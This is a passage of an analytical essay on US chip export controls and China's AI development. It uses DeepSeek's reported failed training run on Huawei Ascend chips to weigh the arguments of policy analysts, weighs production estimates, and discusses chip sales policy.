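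The Cailianshe text doesn't give a chip model or a date for V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware and that full training could begin in 2027. People in the supply chain may know about orders and deliveries, but they are less likely to know whether DeepSeek has a fallback on Nvidia chips, as it did in 2025.

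## Does the episode show that export controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

The failed training run is weak evidence on this question, because people on both sides could have expected Huawei's chips to struggle in 2025. The number of chips Huawei can make and what Chinese labs expect to happen if they lose access to Nvidia's are better evidence. Most well-known participants in the debate argue from facts like these and do not mention R2.

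### Who has cited the episode

Journalists drew the broadest lesson. The Financial Times wrote, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, that DeepSeek's difficulties showed that Chinese chips "still lag behind their US rivals for critical tasks". Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) makes much the same point.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. They also argue that without export controls Huawei would have made far more chips and R2 "would already be here". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Ascend chips were difficult to train on, having more of them would not have fixed the problem. More Ascend chips could, however, have taken over inference and freed DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

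A footnote in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) also cites the failed run, without naming R2. The Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes large chip sales to China, considers whether a complete US ban would lead Beijing to steer Ascend chips to strong labs, whose engineers would then improve Huawei's software. It takes the failed run as a sign that Beijing was already doing this, since DeepSeek had Nvidia chips and tried Ascend anyway. The Institute therefore blames the failure on Chinese officials rather than a lack of Nvidia chips. It writes that officials "made" DeepSeek work with Huawei, while most news accounts say only that they "encouraged" it to.

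Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is one of the most quoted defenders of the controls, but he does not cite R2. His December 2025 paper, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, discusses DeepSeek's test of the 910C, its complaints about a lack of computing power and what it could gain from US chip sales, but not the failed run. Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Finer, who had a similar post under Biden, both told a House committee that the US should keep its controls. Neither Pottinger's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) nor Finer's *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) mentions R2. Allen (2025) made a related case to the Senate in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, also without mentioning R2.

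### The case that the controls work

McGuire argues that Huawei can't make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. He compared the two companies' public roadmaps and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. To estimate total output, he made assumptions that he considered very generous to Huawei:

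| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In this scenario Huawei goes from making 18% as many chips as Nvidia to 40% as many. Its share of computing power still falls, because the average Nvidia chip of 2027 would be roughly 20 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip. The 2% figure therefore depends heavily on Nvidia delivering the speeds it has announced.

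The assumption of 800,000 chips for 2025 is also less generous than McGuire thought. He calls it double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, but that appears to be its forecast for 2026. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

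The published figures for 2026 are forecasts. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs because it would run out of imported high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Bloomberg expected output to rise. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) converts both forecasts into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, counting five 910Cs as about one B300. Converted back into 910Cs, the forecasts run from about 310,000 to 800,000. Even the higher number is below McGuire's middle assumption of one million chips, and it would equal roughly 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

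DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one site. That is more than half of what Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026, so their forecast may have been too low. But this is only a plan, and the chips may arrive over more than one year. The number also fits easily within McGuire's assumptions.

Chinese researchers also say they are short of computing power. Pottinger quotes several from a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent called production capacity the main bottleneck.

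More specific evidence came in November 2026. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, a gap in the controls that Feith had urged the Senate to close (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). On 19 November, a US rule began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times then reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

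The Business Times relied on unnamed sources, and a lab that wants to keep its Nvidia chips has a reason to emphasize the harm of losing them. Still, if Ascend were an adequate substitute, Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a large slowdown. The forecast slowdown would also be worse than R2's delay. DeepSeek lost some months once and could catch up, but a lab that releases a model every year while its rivals release one every six months will keep falling further behind for as long as the restriction lasts.

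### The case that they push China towards self-sufficiency

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China has nearly caught up. Epoch AI quotes him as saying, "We're very, very close." In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this to say it was "nanoseconds behind". If he is right, banning Nvidia's chips gains little time and gives Huawei the Chinese market.

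David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, applied this reasoning to policy. He believed that H20 sales could help counter Huawei, according to Wccftech. Phillips-Robins (2025) explains in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the administration expected Nvidia to take customers from Chinese chipmakers, which would then lack the revenue and user feedback they need to improve their chips.

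By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, so it would profit from more sales there whether or not those sales weakened Huawei. That is a reason to check Huang's claims about Huawei against other evidence. The production estimates don't support his phrase "very, very close". Supporters of the controls have interests too, since Pottinger and Finer both worked for administrations that built them.

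CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, written before the R2 story, also supports Huang's argument. It cites Huawei, which found new suppliers after Washington cut it off from US technology in 2019. Huawei's Pura 70 phones contain 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere. The paper also presents DeepSeek's R1 as a way around the controls, but this example is weaker because DeepSeek built R1 with Nvidia chips. According to TechNode, it used 50,000 of them, including 30,000 H20s.

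Allen agrees that the controls made China want self-sufficiency more. His best example is the memory maker YMTC, which began replacing American technology in 2019 because it feared future controls, before any significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 people worked on the effort full time. But Allen distinguishes wanting self-sufficiency from reaching it sooner. China came to dominate solar cells without any US controls on the equipment, and it made rapid gains in electric cars with help from Tesla. It has had more trouble with chipmaking machines, which he attributes mainly to their complexity.

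YMTC's response also suggests that relaxing the controls now would not undo their effect on Chinese planning, because Chinese companies would still expect Washington to reimpose them.

Ritwik Gupta said training on Huawei's chips was "a matter of time", which fits this side of the debate, but he gave no date. McGuire could agree with him, since a company can learn to train well on Ascend and still be unable to buy enough chips.

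### Chip controls and equipment controls

Chip controls help Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best products out of China, which creates customers for Ascend. Equipment controls hurt it by denying Chinese factories the most advanced machines, which makes Ascend chips worse and scarcer. Allen and Feith think the equipment controls may matter most. CSIS is more sceptical of controls in general but accepts that they can work on chipmaking machines, which are heavy, hard to install and sold in small numbers. Chips are much easier to smuggle. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

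The R2 failure shows very little about the equipment controls, because the chips DeepSeek used may not have come from Chinese factories. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of the controls, according to Patel and colleagues. It had also stockpiled Korean memory, much of which Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of new restrictions and the date they took effect. The Institute for Progress notes that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. If DeepSeek's chips also contained these parts, its training run tested Huawei's design and software on largely foreign-made hardware.

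This separation also allows a mixed policy. Phillips-Robins argues that if Washington wants Nvidia to take Huawei's customers, it should also tighten the equipment controls. Otherwise Huawei can keep expanding production while Chinese labs train on American chips.

### Whether Beijing caused the delay

On a third reading, DeepSeek lost time because Chinese officials pressed it to use Ascend. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu worked under the same US controls but still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, Epoch AI reports, and none of them has a widely reported failure like DeepSeek's. The comparison is imperfect because companies seldom publicise failed runs and Beijing was also pressing other companies to buy Chinese chips. But DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to go back to, so it can't have tried Ascend because it had none.

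It helps to imagine what would have happened if Washington or Beijing had acted differently.

Without US chip controls, DeepSeek could have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as it could afford and would have had little reason to risk its flagship model on Ascend. Beijing might still have pressed it to use Ascend. Allen recalls that Chinese authorities told government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years, under a policy that predates the 2022 chip controls. Even so, R2 would probably have come sooner, unless the main cause of the delay was Liang's dissatisfaction with the model or slow data labelling.

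It is less clear what would have happened if the US had also not restricted Huawei's access to TSMC and foreign memory. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold a chip made with comparable technology. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory for all the dies China could make, Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026. With that many chips in use, far more engineers would have worked on Ascend's software, and DeepSeek's run might have succeeded.

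With US controls but no pressure from Beijing, DeepSeek would probably have trained R2 on its Nvidia chips from the start, as its competitors did with their models, and avoided the failed run. It would still have faced the H20 shortage after April 2025. R2 would probably have come out earlier than it could have after the failed run, but later than without the controls.

The US controls and Beijing's pressure to use Ascend chips probably both contributed to R2's delay. The pressure did harm because Ascend was harder to train on, and the controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to apply it. How much each contributed depends partly on when the pressure began, which is unresolved.

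### Whether selling chips would weaken Huawei

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and about 32% more than the 910C. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that the White House's top technology adviser defended the decision in public testimony in January, while witnesses and lawmakers at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing called on the administration to reverse it.

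Selling Nvidia chips to China can weaken Huawei only if Chinese companies buy them instead of Ascend chips, and Beijing has discouraged this. According to Fortune (2025), it restricted H20 purchases after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China was not getting even America's "third-best stuff". By October 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. The day after the H200 announcement, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering requiring buyers to explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs.

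McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly an attempt to get Washington to allow sales of better chips. If so, Beijing should have welcomed the H200, but Feith told the Senate that China had not received any as of April 2026. He suggests that some officials wanted to force labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells. US licensing rules were also fairly restrictive, so the lack of deliveries doesn't prove that McGuire was wrong.

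Beijing's stance is a serious problem for Sacks's argument. If Beijing blocks Nvidia's chips, Huawei keeps its customers. If it lets in only enough to cover what Huawei can't supply, Huawei still sells everything it makes and Chinese labs get extra computing power. In January 2026, Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said the purpose of imports was "to catch up better", in Pottinger's translation.

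H200 sales could add a lot to China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no chip exports to China or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy or how soon US labs would use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

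A better argument for selling chips to China is that engineers who can get Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA instead of helping Huawei improve its software. The R2 episode gives this some support, because DeepSeek's engineers worked with Huawei's on the failed run and have since published a good deal of Ascend software. But DeepSeek already had Nvidia chips when Beijing asked it to try Ascend, so selling it more would not necessarily have kept its engineers from working with Huawei. The Institute for Progress adds that better software is of little use if Huawei can't make enough chips to run it.

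Beijing's restrictions also weaken the argument that Chinese labs' complaints of a chip shortage show the US controls are working, because those restrictions may have caused part of the shortage.

### How much a failed run can show

People who believe the controls hold China back and people who believe they push it towards self-sufficiency would both expect an early attempt to train a flagship model on Ascend to fail. The second group would expect this because new chips and software usually fail before they improve.

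Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks export controls are equally likely to slow China or make it self-sufficient, and that the chance of failing to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025 was 90% under the first view and 75% under the second. The failure raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. A success would have been more informative, because it would have lowered that probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%.

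The two views can also both be true over different periods. The controls could leave Chinese labs short of computing power until 2030 and still help Huawei become a stronger competitor after that. A delay to one model in 2025 can't show which effect will be larger in the end.

DeepSeek's reported plan to pre-train V5 on Ascend will be a better test, because the two views lead to different predictions. People who think the controls are making China self-sufficient should expect the run to work at a reasonable speed and other labs to follow. McGuire's estimates imply that even if the run works, there won't be enough chips for many labs to copy it. A successful run still wouldn't show that the controls were the cause, since China also built world-leading solar and electric car industries without such controls.
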